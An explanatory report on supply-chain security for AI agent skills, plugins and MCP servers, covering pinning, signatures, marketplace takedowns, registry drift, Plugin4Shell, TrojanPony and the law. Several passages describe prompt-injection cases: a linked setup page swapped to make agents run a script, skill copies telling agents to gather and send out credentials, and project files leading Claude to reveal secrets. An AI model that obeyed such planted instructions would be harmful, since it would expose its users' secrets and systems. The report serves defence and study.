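Here $h$ is the hash function, $n_1$ is the name of the first file and $f_1$ is its contents. If anyone changes one letter in the supplier list, that file's hash changes, and so does $H$.

Suppose one of Tom's colleagues reads version 1.0 of invoice-renamer, approves it, and pins the skill to that version by recording its hash, $H$, in the company's settings. When Tom installs the skill, his harness downloads the files, calculates their hash, and stops if it differs from $H$. The recorded hash must come from somewhere an attacker doesn't control. If Tom gets both the files and the hash from the same website, anyone who breaks into that site can replace both.

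Git gives every commit (a recorded snapshot of a project) a hash, which a plugin list can use to pin a plugin to that commit. Pinning to a version label such as "1.0" is weaker, because a maintainer may be able to move the label to a different commit.

A matching hash shows that Tom has the files his colleague approved, but it is no evidence of who wrote them or how good the review was.

### Signatures and build attestations

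When Ines releases version 1.1, its hash will differ from the pinned one, as it should. Tom can't tell from the hash alone whether the update came from Ines, but her digital signature can provide evidence that it did.

In the traditional method, Ines keeps a private key secret and shares the matching public key with everyone. Her computer uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash, $s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H)$. Tom's harness then runs $\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H, s)$, which succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed that exact hash. Tom still needs to know that the public key belongs to Ines. A thief who copies her private key can also sign as Ines until somebody discovers the theft.

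Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets publishers sign their work without keeping a private key for years. Red Hat, the software company where the project began, describes its main parts in a guide to securing Claude Code plugins. To sign version 1.1, Ines logs in with an existing account, such as her GitHub account, and her computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate service, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the new public key to her account and is valid for about ten minutes. Her computer signs the hash and discards the private key, and a public log called Rekor records the signature.

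Tom's harness can then check that the signature matches the files, that the certificate names Ines's account, and that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid. Ines can watch the log for signatures in her name that she didn't make. But Tom must know which account to expect. If Ines uses the account ines-dev, a valid signature from ines-tools should make him suspicious.

A genuine signature does not prove that a package matches the public source code. Malware on Ines's laptop might add a script while she is packing the files, and she would unknowingly sign the altered package. To avoid this, she can have a build service, such as GitHub Actions, create the package directly from her repository. The service signs a build attestation, a statement that the package with hash $H$ came from a particular repository and commit through a particular process. Tom's colleague can read the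 source at that commit, and Tom's harness can check that the package came from it.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades such evidence. Its first build level requires a record of how the package was made. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the third adds protections against forgery by the project's own build steps. A skill usually has little to build, so the record mainly confirms that the published files match those in the repository.

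npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, also offer trusted publishing. The registry accepts releases from one chosen repository and workflow, which identifies itself with a short-lived token, so there is no permanent publishing password to steal.

A signed item can still be malicious. Suppose Ines adds a line to version 1.2 that copies every invoice to her own server. She commits the change, has GitHub build the package, and signs it. The hash will match, the signature will be valid, and the attestation will be accurate. All of this would also be true if somebody stole her GitHub login and released version 1.2 as her. The signature would still help once the malicious code was discovered, because the registry could find everything else the account had signed.

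### What AI marketplaces check now

Few AI marketplaces use signatures. Koc and colleagues show signing as the last step in ClawHub's checks before publication, but on 31 May 2026 they labelled it "proposed, not yet implemented". NVIDIA says its verified skills have been scanned, reviewed and signed.

Accounts differ on whether Claude Code's plugins are pinned to a fixed version. In August, Red Hat wrote that the marketplace had no code signing and no pinning by content hash, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was on its main branch at the time. A month later, *Plugin4Shell*, a report from the security company AIR, described marketplaces that pin plugins to reviewed commits. Both can be right if pinning is optional for the people who maintain plugin lists, in which case Tom would have to check each list.

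| Marketplace | Publisher identity | Files |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Account, with a process for disputing names since June 2026 | Published versions can't change; signing only proposed as of 31 May 2026 |
| NVIDIA's verified skills | NVIDIA reviews the skill | Signed |
| Claude Code plugin lists | Up to each list's maintainer | Some lists pin a commit; no signatures, according to Red Hat |
| Official MCP registry, at its 2025 opening | Control of the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name | Code stays with package registries or remote servers |
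| GPT Store | Builder's name or web domain | Chatbot stays on OpenAI's servers |

A plugin that distributes its code through npm or PyPI can use those registries' support for Sigstore even if the AI marketplace doesn't support it. This protects Tom only if his harness, or the package installer it uses, checks the signature.

### A skill whose linked page changed

A hash covers a skill's own files but not the web pages they link to. AIR exploited this in an experiment published in June 2026. It built a skill called brand-landingpage for designing web pages with Stitch, a real Google tool. It submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

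The skill told agents to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a web address AIR controlled. According to The Next Web, the address at first led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. AIR says the script collected only the user's email address.

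Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, retraced the experiment through the submission, its review and the file, which was still on GitHub in September. The skill contained instructions for agents to treat the linked page as authoritative and to handle the setup without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that this is sensible advice for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was wrong. It belonged to AIR instead of Google, and a reviewer would have had to look up Google's real address to notice.

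Pinning would not have helped, because AIR never changed the skill's files. A marketplace could reduce the risk by requiring publishers to include setup instructions in the folder, where the hash covers them. Reviewers could also compare every linked domain with the real product's site. These steps would make a swap harder, though they would not make the linked software safe.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed the number, and AIR was about to launch its own managed skill marketplace. The weakness exists regardless of the number, and attackers were already exploiting it with the fake prerequisites described earlier.

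### Copies that later turned harmful

Attackers can also change the skill itself after publishing it. In August 2026, the research group Zenity Labs reported a campaign on skills.sh that used copies of existing skills. The copies were harmless at first. Once the copies had many installs, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them away.

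One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar stresses that the figure doesn't represent unique users and that Zenity couldn't say how many people had fallen victim. The total may include people who installed a harmless version and never updated it, and skills.sh can count the same person more than once. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified.

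Pinning could have helped here, because a user who had pinned a harmless copy would have kept it. A signature would have helped only users who knew the original author's account, because the copy's publisher could have signed it with their own valid identity.

A skill can change hands without changing its name, and whoever takes over its repository also inherits its users. AIR says, again based on its own figures, that repository takeovers affected 925 skills already in use on 134,000 agents. A pin would keep the new owner's files from reaching a skill's users until somebody approved them.

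### How often MCP servers change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured changes across the whole official MCP registry. In August 2026 the registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Of these servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan made 37,160 comparisons between consecutive versions.

Between versions, 51.1% of the 8,900 servers changed their description, software packages or remote address. 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent drift, a change in meaning or destination while the identifiers stayed the same. The most serious kind was a move to a different host, which sent requests under the same server name to a different internet address and affected 370 servers (4.2%). The protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the server.

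| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description changed | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Much of the silent drift may be trivial, because every rewritten description counts as drift, even if the publisher only corrected a spelling mistake. Kraishan also expects that most of the 370 moves were routine, but a user can't tell a routine move from a takeover by looking at the registry.

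The figures also leave out changes to a server's tool definitions, which may be the most important changes. The registry doesn't record these definitions, which include the names and descriptions that the model reads when choosing a tool. A publisher could therefore rewrite all of a server's tools without changing its listing.

At least half of the servers that changed did so on the first day, which means a review of the first version can be out of date within hours. Publishers may have been correcting mistakes in new listings, so this doesn't show that a server is likely to change on the day Tom installs it.

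Kraishan then tested whether servers that drifted also had more security weaknesses. A scanner with 31 patterns searched the source code of 14,353 servers and reported a high-severity weakness in 11.1% of them. Most of these servers accepted network connections without proper authentication, which makes them vulnerable rather than malicious.

One person checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 165 of them (56%) correct. The share that were correct ranged from 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run their own commands, to 93% for dependencies without a fixed version. The sample had 42 findings of each kind, so rare and error-prone kinds counted as much as common ones. Weighting each kind by the number of servers it affected raises the overall share to about 68%. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the servers had a high-severity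 weakness. The scanner found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but it could have missed disguised ones.

Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding, where the odds are the share of servers with a finding divided by the share without one. If 7% of the other servers had a finding, their odds would be 7 ÷ 93, or 0.075. The odds for drifting servers would be 2.96 times that, or 0.223, which means 18% of them would have a finding. They would then be about 2.6 times as likely to have one, slightly less than the odds ratio of 2.96.

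The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.56 to 3.42, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But drift may not cause the weaknesses; Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance leads to both. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of code, and the scanner reported more weaknesses in larger projects. Silent drift is therefore a reasonable way to choose which servers to inspect first, but weak evidence against any particular server.

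Stars were a poor guide, with almost no correlation with the number of findings across all the scanned servers. When Kraishan compared servers of similar size, age and upkeep, the odds of a serious finding were roughly a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to have more code, which offsets much of that advantage. Among the most-starred tenth of servers, 7.5% had a serious finding, compared with 11.1% of all scanned servers.

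The rate was highest, at 18.6%, in the second-lowest tenth of servers by stars. The 7,156 servers with no stars fill almost the entire lower half of the ranking, so the lowest tenths must all have had no stars, and something else must explain the difference between them. The data therefore don't fit Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second-lowest tenth are visible enough to attract users but not enough to attract scrutiny.

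Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions and require users to consent again when a server moves to a new host. Until the registry does this, a harness can store the host and package hash from the first installation and warn the user if either changes. This can't protect users from a server that was malicious from the start.

### Plugin4Shell

A pin protects users only if the harness checks it. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) had skipped that check when installing plugins.

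When a marketplace had reviewed a plugin and pinned it to one commit, the harness asked Git for that commit, assumed it had received it, and reported a successful installation. But Git can interpret some requests in more than one way, and somebody who controlled the plugin's repository could use this to supply different files. The harness never compared the installed files with the pin, so the attacker didn't have to break the hash function. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that the missing check takes one line of code, which looks up the installed commit and stops if it isn't the pinned one.

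The attack also worked on plugins that people had already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*), so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything. The attacker still needed control of the plugin's repository, either as its publisher or by taking it over. AIR's figure of millions of affected agents counts those exposed to the flaw, not those attacked.

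AIR had built working demonstrations in May and told the companies in June.

| Harness | Response by 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Google directed Gemini CLI's users to Antigravity, another of its products. AIR argues that marketplaces couldn't fully solve the problem themselves, because the harness decides which files it installs. That seems right, since a marketplace can publish a correct pin but can't inspect a user's machine to see what arrived.

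### Choosing when to update

Pinning blocks bad updates but also delays good ones. Users got the fix for Plugin4Shell by updating their harness, so a company that had frozen Claude Code at an older version to avoid surprises would have kept the flaw.

One compromise is to wait a week before accepting an update, in case somebody finds a problem with it. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 1,000 is malicious and that others discover 80% of malicious updates within a week. By waiting, Tom avoids an average of 0.8 malicious updates per 1,000. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 updates fix a security weakness, and that each day without a fix carries a 0.1% chance that someone exploits the weakness. The delay then exposes him to an average of 20 × 7 × 0.001 = 0.14 successful attacks. If both kinds of attack do the same damage, waiting is the better choice.

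If attackers are already using the weakness, waiting can do more harm than good. With these numbers, it does so once the daily chance of an attack exceeds about 0.57%. Urgent fixes should therefore skip the waiting period. But attackers could describe a malicious update as an urgent fix, so somebody should read the changes first, or at least confirm the weakness through a source other than the publisher.

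A waiting period also works only if somebody examines the update in the meantime. Researchers and early users may do this for a popular plugin, but for a skill with ten users, a week without reported problems is very weak evidence that the update is safe.

Reading every update takes time. The 8,900 MCP servers with several versions averaged about four updates each in less than a year, so a company that had pinned 30 of them might have had around 125 updates to approve. Most would probably be small, and a harness that showed what had changed would make reviewing them much quicker.

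Tom can't make this choice for the code behind a remote MCP server. He can pin the server's address and have his harness warn him if the tool descriptions change, but he gets the operator's security fixes and any harmful changes immediately.

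## Removal, permissions and responsibility after installation

Pinning an item to one version protects a user from bad updates, but it can also keep a bad version on their machine after a marketplace has deleted it. Deleting a listing stops new installations from that page. It doesn't remove copies that users have already installed or that other sites host. The harm after that depends on who can reach those copies and how much the item can do where it runs.

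### From a report to a takedown

If someone discovers that a stranger's copy of invoice-renamer steals passwords and reports it to ClawHub, staff can hide the listing while they investigate, then delete it and ban the account.

The speed of removal has varied. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* describes an early campaign in which most of the malicious skills stayed online after researchers had reported them to ClawHub's maintainer, who admitted that the registry couldn't be secured. Pluto Security's *Clawing Out*, from February 2026, describes a related batch that imitated popular skills. The maintainer quickly removed those skills and banned their publishers, but another account soon uploaded more of the same kind.

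Pluto Security then checked whether the removed skills were still available. One of them, bird-js, was still on SkillsMP because its files remained in a GitHub repository that SkillsMP used. The SkillsMP page still displayed the malicious instructions. It listed OpenClaw as the author and showed the stars and forks of the whole repository, which made the copy look more trustworthy than an unknown publisher's listing on ClawHub. People could also download the files as a ZIP archive or through an installation tool without visiting ClawHub.

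Pluto Security concludes that a removal like this is a notification, not a security control. That goes a bit far, since taking a skill off the main registry must prevent some installations. But a leftover copy can still reach new victims without much publicity, because agents can discover it on their own, as Island found with the FakeGit repositories.

Warning existing users is harder than deleting a page, because the marketplace has to know who they are or control something on their machines.

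| Where the item came from | Effect of a takedown on new users | Reaching people who already have it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | Nobody can open the chatbot | The same step cuts them off, because it runs on OpenAI's servers |
| ClawHub | Nobody can install it from ClawHub | ClawHub has install records for some logged-in users, so it could warn them |
| skills.sh | The listing goes, but the files stay on GitHub | The site discards the identifiers it uses to count installs |
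| SkillsMP | The listing goes, but the files stay on GitHub | Copied files are outside the site's control |
| Official MCP registry | The listing goes, but a remote server keeps running | The server's address stays in each user's settings |

Microsoft's marketplace for the code editor VS Code uninstalls a blocked extension from users' machines, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). This requires an editor that carries out the marketplace's removal instructions, whereas a skill can be a plain folder that several harnesses read.

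Automatic updates are a partial substitute. If an attacker takes over Ines's repository and she gets it back, she can release a clean version, and harnesses that update automatically will install it. This doesn't help when the publisher is the attacker, because nobody will release a clean version.

### TrojanPony

On 26 November 2026, the security company AIR published *TrojanPony*, a report on a malware campaign that continued after the account behind it was gone. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes AIR's findings in detail. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins, including one called ponytail. The copies worked like the originals but, on Windows, also installed a program that stole passwords and other secrets.

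The attacker bundled a genuine updater for Notepad++, a text editor, with a malicious file that the updater loaded when it ran. The updater's digital signature was valid, but it covered only the updater.

The original account was gone by the time of the report, but AIR still counted 487 public repositories containing the malicious files. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) gives the breakdown.

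| Repositories | Number |
|---|---|
| Forks of the malicious skills | 413 |
| A fake PC version of the game GTA VI, with its copies | 51 |
| Hijacked repositories of a real developer | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

A fork is a copy of a repository under another GitHub account. Public forks survive when the owner deletes the original, so each of the 413 forks has to be cleaned up separately. The number of forks doesn't measure the number of victims, because people fork projects without running them, and bots can create forks too. Bots made 50 of the copies of the fake game. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, a total that AIR suspects somebody inflated.

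The hijacked repositories are more worrying than their number suggests, because anyone who checked the publisher's identity would have found the legitimate developer. The attacker used a stolen access token, a code that works like a password, to add the malicious files to the developer's own projects, one of which had about 3,300 stars. The attacker also added an automated job that sent out further secrets.

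Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the fake ponytail was still on skills.sh on 29 November, three days after AIR's report. The page offered an install command and showed passes from security audits by Gen, Socket and Snyk. In June, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits had got past the scanners that skills.sh then used, usually in less than an hour. It is unsurprising that a scanner would miss an attack, but still showing three passes after a public report is harder to excuse, because by then skills.sh no longer needed a scanner to find the malware.

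Marketplaces and GitHub could deal with many leftover copies by searching for the hashes of files that researchers have already identified. An attacker can evade this search by changing the file slightly, but other people's forgotten forks usually stay unchanged.

Deleting the skill's folder doesn't clean an infected machine, since the malware installs itself elsewhere and survives a restart. Zahn advises victims to reinstall Windows and then use a clean device to change every password and token, beginning with those for GitHub. They should also check their repositories for changes they didn't make. Until a victim replaces a stolen token, the attacker can use it to publish more copies.

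### What permissions can and can't limit

Permissions limit the damage a harmful item can do before anyone catches it. They work best for jobs that need little access. Invoice-renamer, for example, needs one folder and no internet connection. If Tom runs it in a sandbox that contains only a copy of that folder and blocks the network, a malicious version can misname or delete the copies, but it can't read his saved passwords or send the invoices to anyone.

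Suppose Ines also publishes invoice-chaser, which reads Tom's email to find unpaid invoices and sends reminders to customers. A sandbox can keep it away from Tom's other files, but blocking access to his mailbox would make the skill useless. A malicious version could send customers new bank details from Tom's real address, using the same access that the legitimate version needs.

Tom can still narrow the agent's access. He could give it a separate mailbox that receives only invoices, restrict it to existing customers' addresses, or let it write drafts that he sends himself. He could still send a draft with the wrong bank details if he didn't read it carefully.

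| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Access to unrelated messages, files and money | Misuse of whatever the separate account holds |
| Sandbox | Access to the rest of the machine | Misuse of the files and accounts inside it |
| Network limits | Contact with unapproved sites | Theft through an approved site, such as an email service |
| Declared capabilities | Undeclared actions, if the harness enforces the declaration | Misuse of a declared power |
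| Confirmation prompts | Actions that the user notices and refuses | Approval out of habit |

The list of pre-approved tools in a skill's metadata deserves particular care because a long list can mean fewer warnings for the user. The publisher is asking for trust, and a dishonest one has good reason to list more tools than the skill needs.

Frequent confirmation prompts can cause what Pluto Security calls permission fatigue. If an agent asks a user for approval 100 times a day and the user carefully reads only one request in ten, a harmful request has a 90% chance of getting past them. The user would be more likely to read each request carefully if the agent asked only about rare and serious actions, such as sending money or writing to a new address.

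### What the harnesses enforce

Harnesses differ in how much they restrict by default. In 2025, Codex ran the agent's commands in a sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder and blocked the network unless the user permitted more. Claude Code relied mainly on asking the user before running commands, and added an optional sandbox that October. In early 2026, OpenClaw ran tools directly on the user's machine unless the user turned its sandbox on.

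A sandbox for the agent's commands may not cover everything in a plugin, because the harness starts some parts itself. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that no component of a Claude Code plugin ran in a sandbox. A plugin's hooks could run at the start of every session, before the user typed anything. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor had shown that a malicious hook could get past the approval prompt and help steal the user's files.

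According to Novaknown, a company's administrator can stop skills in Claude Code from running shell commands and can limit which marketplaces developers install plugins from. Blocking shell commands would also disable many legitimate skills, since signs of such commands appear in more than half of the skills on ClawHub.

DeepSeek Harness, an open-source harness released in 2026, is harder to secure because almost every part of it is a plugin. DeepSeek lists the sandbox among the parts that users can freely replace, so a plugin may supply the sandbox meant to contain other plugins. On 1 September, 雷峰网's *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板* reported that the strictest security setting had no real effect and that an installed plugin could read the user's API key. The harness was then an early preview, so DeepSeek may have fixed these problems since.

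### Approved lists and private copies

A company can spare its employees these decisions by keeping a list of approved items. It can also run a private registry, sometimes called a mirror, that holds copies of those items at pinned versions. Employees then install from the mirror, and changes on GitHub or ClawHub don't reach them until somebody approves the new version.

JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a commercial version of this. The company's registry scans each skill at upload and separates strong evidence of malice from behaviour that could be innocent in context, such as telling the agent to install another, unverified skill from GitHub. The customer's existing security policies then determine what happens to the skill.

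A mirror makes removal easier, because the company can delete a skill in one place and keep a record of who downloaded it. But a public takedown doesn't remove the mirror's copy, so somebody has to follow security reports and act on them. Pluto Security recommends recording which skills are installed, where they came from, who approved them and what they can access. It also recommends planning how to disable a skill quickly and replace the credentials it could access.

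If a company's 200 employees each request one new skill a month and half the requests are duplicates, the company has 100 skills to review. At 30 minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours a month, not counting updates. Requiring a second reviewer doubles that. Red Hat wants two people to look at every change to a plugin, but concedes that this can feel like a ceremony on a small project.

Employees who have to wait for approval may also bypass the approved list. Anyone who can open SKILL.md can paste its instructions into a conversation, and the list won't show that they did. This will probably be common at a company that takes three weeks to approve a harmless formatting skill.

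With an approved list, the delay may matter more than the loss of choice. A list of 50 skills leaves out nearly everything on ClawHub, but nearly all the public software skills in *SWE-Skills-Bench* made no significant difference. A software team could therefore do without most of the catalogue with little effect. A team in a specialised field, where good skills have helped more, has a better reason to pay for quick reviews.

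### Who checks, according to the marketplaces

Marketplaces generally leave the final check to the person installing. An OpenClaw security audit for a DeepSeek plugin reports no findings, but warns that this doesn't guarantee the plugin is risk-free and tells users to review the access it requests. Anthropic's directory terms, as Novaknown quotes them, say the company "is not obligated to monitor" what developers list. Developers also agree to protect Anthropic from resulting claims.

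Red Hat reports that Pluto Security found a way for a file in somebody else's project to pass instructions to Claude through Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official Claude Code marketplace. All five of the researchers' test files got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal secrets. Anthropic closed the report because the software was working as designed. Users had already said that they trusted the project's folder, and Anthropic treated that as trust in any instructions inside it. This position is consistent, but few people who click to trust a folder are likely to realise that they are also agreeing to trust the instructions in it.

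Anthropic offers scanning of third-party skills and plugins on Enterprise plans, according to its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. Scanning is on by default for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. When somebody uploads or edits a skill or plugin, Claude examines it, usually within two minutes, and returns a pass, a warning or a fail.

If the scan returns a warning, users can still use the item after acknowledging it. A fail blocks the item unless somebody with the right permission overrides the result, and the override covers only that version. A pass means the scan found no signs of deliberate malice, so a carelessly written skill can still pass.

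The scan has considerable gaps. It skips items that were in the organisation before it was turned on, and it doesn't cover MCP servers. It also isn't available to organisations that use their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use the settings for US health-privacy law. These organisations probably include some of the customers with the most sensitive information.

Novaknown objects to limiting the scan to Enterprise plans. Anthropic opened its add-on marketplace to Team plans, which can have as few as two people, but Enterprise requires at least 20 seats. A ten-person company would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs to get the scan. Team administrators also can't see the files of skills that employees create, so they can't easily check those skills themselves.

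This criticism seems right, though TrojanPony's three passes are a reason not to expect too much from scanners. Anthropic already stores scan results, so a second upload of the same skill gets a result almost instantly. Extending those results to small companies that install the same public skills should cost very little, and these companies are the least likely to have anyone who can read the code instead.

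DeepSeek hasn't yet taken on this role. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) reported on 6 November that an official marketplace was still only planned. There were already about 35,000 third-party plugins, and roughly 60% of active users (about 920,000 people) had made or installed at least one. According to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026), an experimental feature lets users add outside indexes and install plugins from them.

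DeepSeek has promised to improve security, but developers' immediate complaint was about updates. 快科技's *DeepSeek Harness插件系统被吐槽 负责人承诺升级* (2026) reports that a new version of the harness could stop plugins from working, or even stop the harness from starting. An official store could test plugins against each new version before its release, which third-party indexes aren't well placed to do.

### What the law requires

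The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It requires a site that stores other people's items to let anyone report illegal content and to give publishers reasons when it removes their items. The site isn't liable for an illegal item it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of one and fails to act promptly. Governments can't require it to monitor everything it stores. An index that collects listings from GitHub on its own initiative is harder to classify.

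Anyone reporting illegal content under the Act has to say where it is, so a report about one TrojanPony repository doesn't automatically oblige GitHub to find the 413 forks. A report that listed all the forks would be hard for GitHub to ignore.

The Act also requires an online marketplace to inform consumers who bought something illegal through it from a professional seller in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, are exempt from this duty but must still accept reports. The rule probably doesn't cover a free skill from a hobbyist, and most skills in these marketplaces are free.

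The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its main requirements, such as secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product have had to report it within 24 hours. They must also inform affected users. A company that sells a harness or a paid plugin in the EU would normally have these duties.

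Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Ines has no duties under the Act for a skill she gives away, but that could change if she sold it or used it to attract customers to a paid service. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use, such as foundations, have lighter duties and don't face fines. Hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market.

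The Act defines software as computer code, so it may not cover a skill that contains only English instructions, even if an agent could do serious damage by following them. The attackers behind TrojanPony wouldn't have complied with the Act in any case.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, but has a similar exemption for free software outside commercial activity. An online platform can also be liable if it presents a product in a way that leads an average consumer to think the platform supplied it. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company whose keys were stolen would have to rely on other law.

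In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects sites from most claims over content that others publish. In 2024, an appeals court applied it to claims against Apple over a fake cryptocurrency wallet in the App Store. The protection doesn't extend to a site's own statements, so a marketplace that falsely advertised its checks could still be liable.

### Whether marketplaces should be liable

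The first argument for making marketplaces pay for harm caused by the items they list is that central review saves time. If 1,000 people each spend 15 minutes reviewing a skill before installing it, they spend 250 hours on a review the marketplace could do once. The marketplace can also employ someone who reads code. Its rankings influence which items people find, and it is easier to locate than an attacker with a deleted account. Without liability, the marketplace gains from a bigger catalogue while its users bear the losses from harmful items.

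The objection is that a free registry couldn't afford to pay for the damage. If 0.3% of ClawHub's 85,000 skills were malicious and each of those 255 skills did $10,000 of damage, the bill would be $2.55 million, or $30 for every skill listed. ClawHub would have to charge publishers or reject nearly everyone it didn't know. Ines, who earns nothing from invoice-renamer, might not bother to publish it.

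Liability would also encourage a marketplace to remove anything a scanner flagged, even though most flags are false alarms. Publishers that ClawHub turned away could still put their files on GitHub, where the files would face fewer checks and agents would still find them. The large companies that could afford liability insurance would end up running most of the market.

These objections are strong against making marketplaces liable for every malicious item, including ones that careful reviewers would have missed. They are much weaker once a marketplace has received a specific report. Deleting a listing, withdrawing its passes and searching the site for identical files all take little work. A marketplace that keeps offering a known password stealer can't blame the difficulty of detection. A paid store has even less excuse, because it takes money for each sale and knows whom to warn.

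## What older software marketplaces tried

Code registries let strangers publish long before AI skills existed. npm, for JavaScript packages, dates from 2010, and PyPI, for Python, is older. Browser extensions, phone apps and voice assistants then brought the same worries to people who don't write code. These marketplaces have tried most of the measures that ClawHub and its rivals are now adopting, and there is good evidence of how well some of these measures work.

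### The npm worms

A package often relies on other packages, called its dependencies, so installing it can bring in code from hundreds of strangers. Until July 2026, npm's installer also automatically ran any setup scripts in those packages.

In September 2025, a worm (a program that copies itself) called Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm. On each infected machine, it searched for passwords and access tokens and posted them to public GitHub repositories. If it found an npm publishing token, it added itself to every package the token's owner could publish, and those packages then infected developers who installed them.

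A second wave in November had reached about 700 packages and more than 19,000 GitHub repositories by the time IT Pro reported on it. The two waves together reached more than 1,000 packages and an estimated 25,000 repositories, according to a count by the security company ReversingLabs cited in Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

Such attacks became common in 2026. On 31 March, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a library with over 100 million downloads a week, and released two malicious versions. ChainDrop, another worm, followed in August. Muncaster (2026) counts 400 affected packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar counts over 1,300 in *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the packages'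 normal monthly traffic, not infections.

GitHub, which owns npm, and other makers of developer tools responded with several changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) and a timeline by the blogger Stéphane Robert describe most of them. In the table, pnpm is an alternative installer for npm packages, and Dependabot is a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's dependencies.

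| Date | Change | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | PyPI requires two-factor login | Everyone |
| April 2026 | pnpm waits 24 hours before installing a new version | Everyone, unless they turn it off |
| By July 2026 | npm freezes a high-impact account for 72 hours after a change of email address | Publishers of important packages |
| By July 2026 | npm can hold a release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor | Publishers who choose it |
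| July 2026 | npm 12 stops running dependencies' setup scripts | Everyone who upgrades, unless they allow a script |
| July 2026 | Dependabot waits three days before proposing an update | Everyone, unless they change it |
| July 2026 | PyPI refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old | Everyone |

The change to setup scripts closes the worms' usual way in. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes a malicious setup script as the first step of the attacks. Many developers were probably still using older versions when ChainDrop struck, about four weeks after npm 12 came out, so the attack isn't evidence that the change failed. Measuring the change's effect would require comparing infections among people with and without the new version. The change can't stop malicious code that runs later, when a developer uses the package.

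### Protecting publishers' accounts

ReversingLabs found 891 cases of malware on PyPI in 2025, down 43% from 1,575 in 2024. It links the fall to trusted publishing and mandatory two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Over the same period, npm accounted for 90% of the malicious open-source activity the company found.

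This is a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. Requiring two-factor login doesn't stop people from uploading their own malicious packages, because an attacker can turn it on for a new account as easily as anyone else. The attackers may have moved to npm because its automatic setup scripts suited them better.

Some second factors also resist phishing better than others. A week before Shai-Hulud, a phishing email got the maintainer of two very popular npm packages, chalk and debug, to enter a password and a one-time code on a fake site. A hardware key or passkey would not have responded to the wrong web address. According to PyPI (2025), more than 52% of its active users had a second factor that resists phishing.

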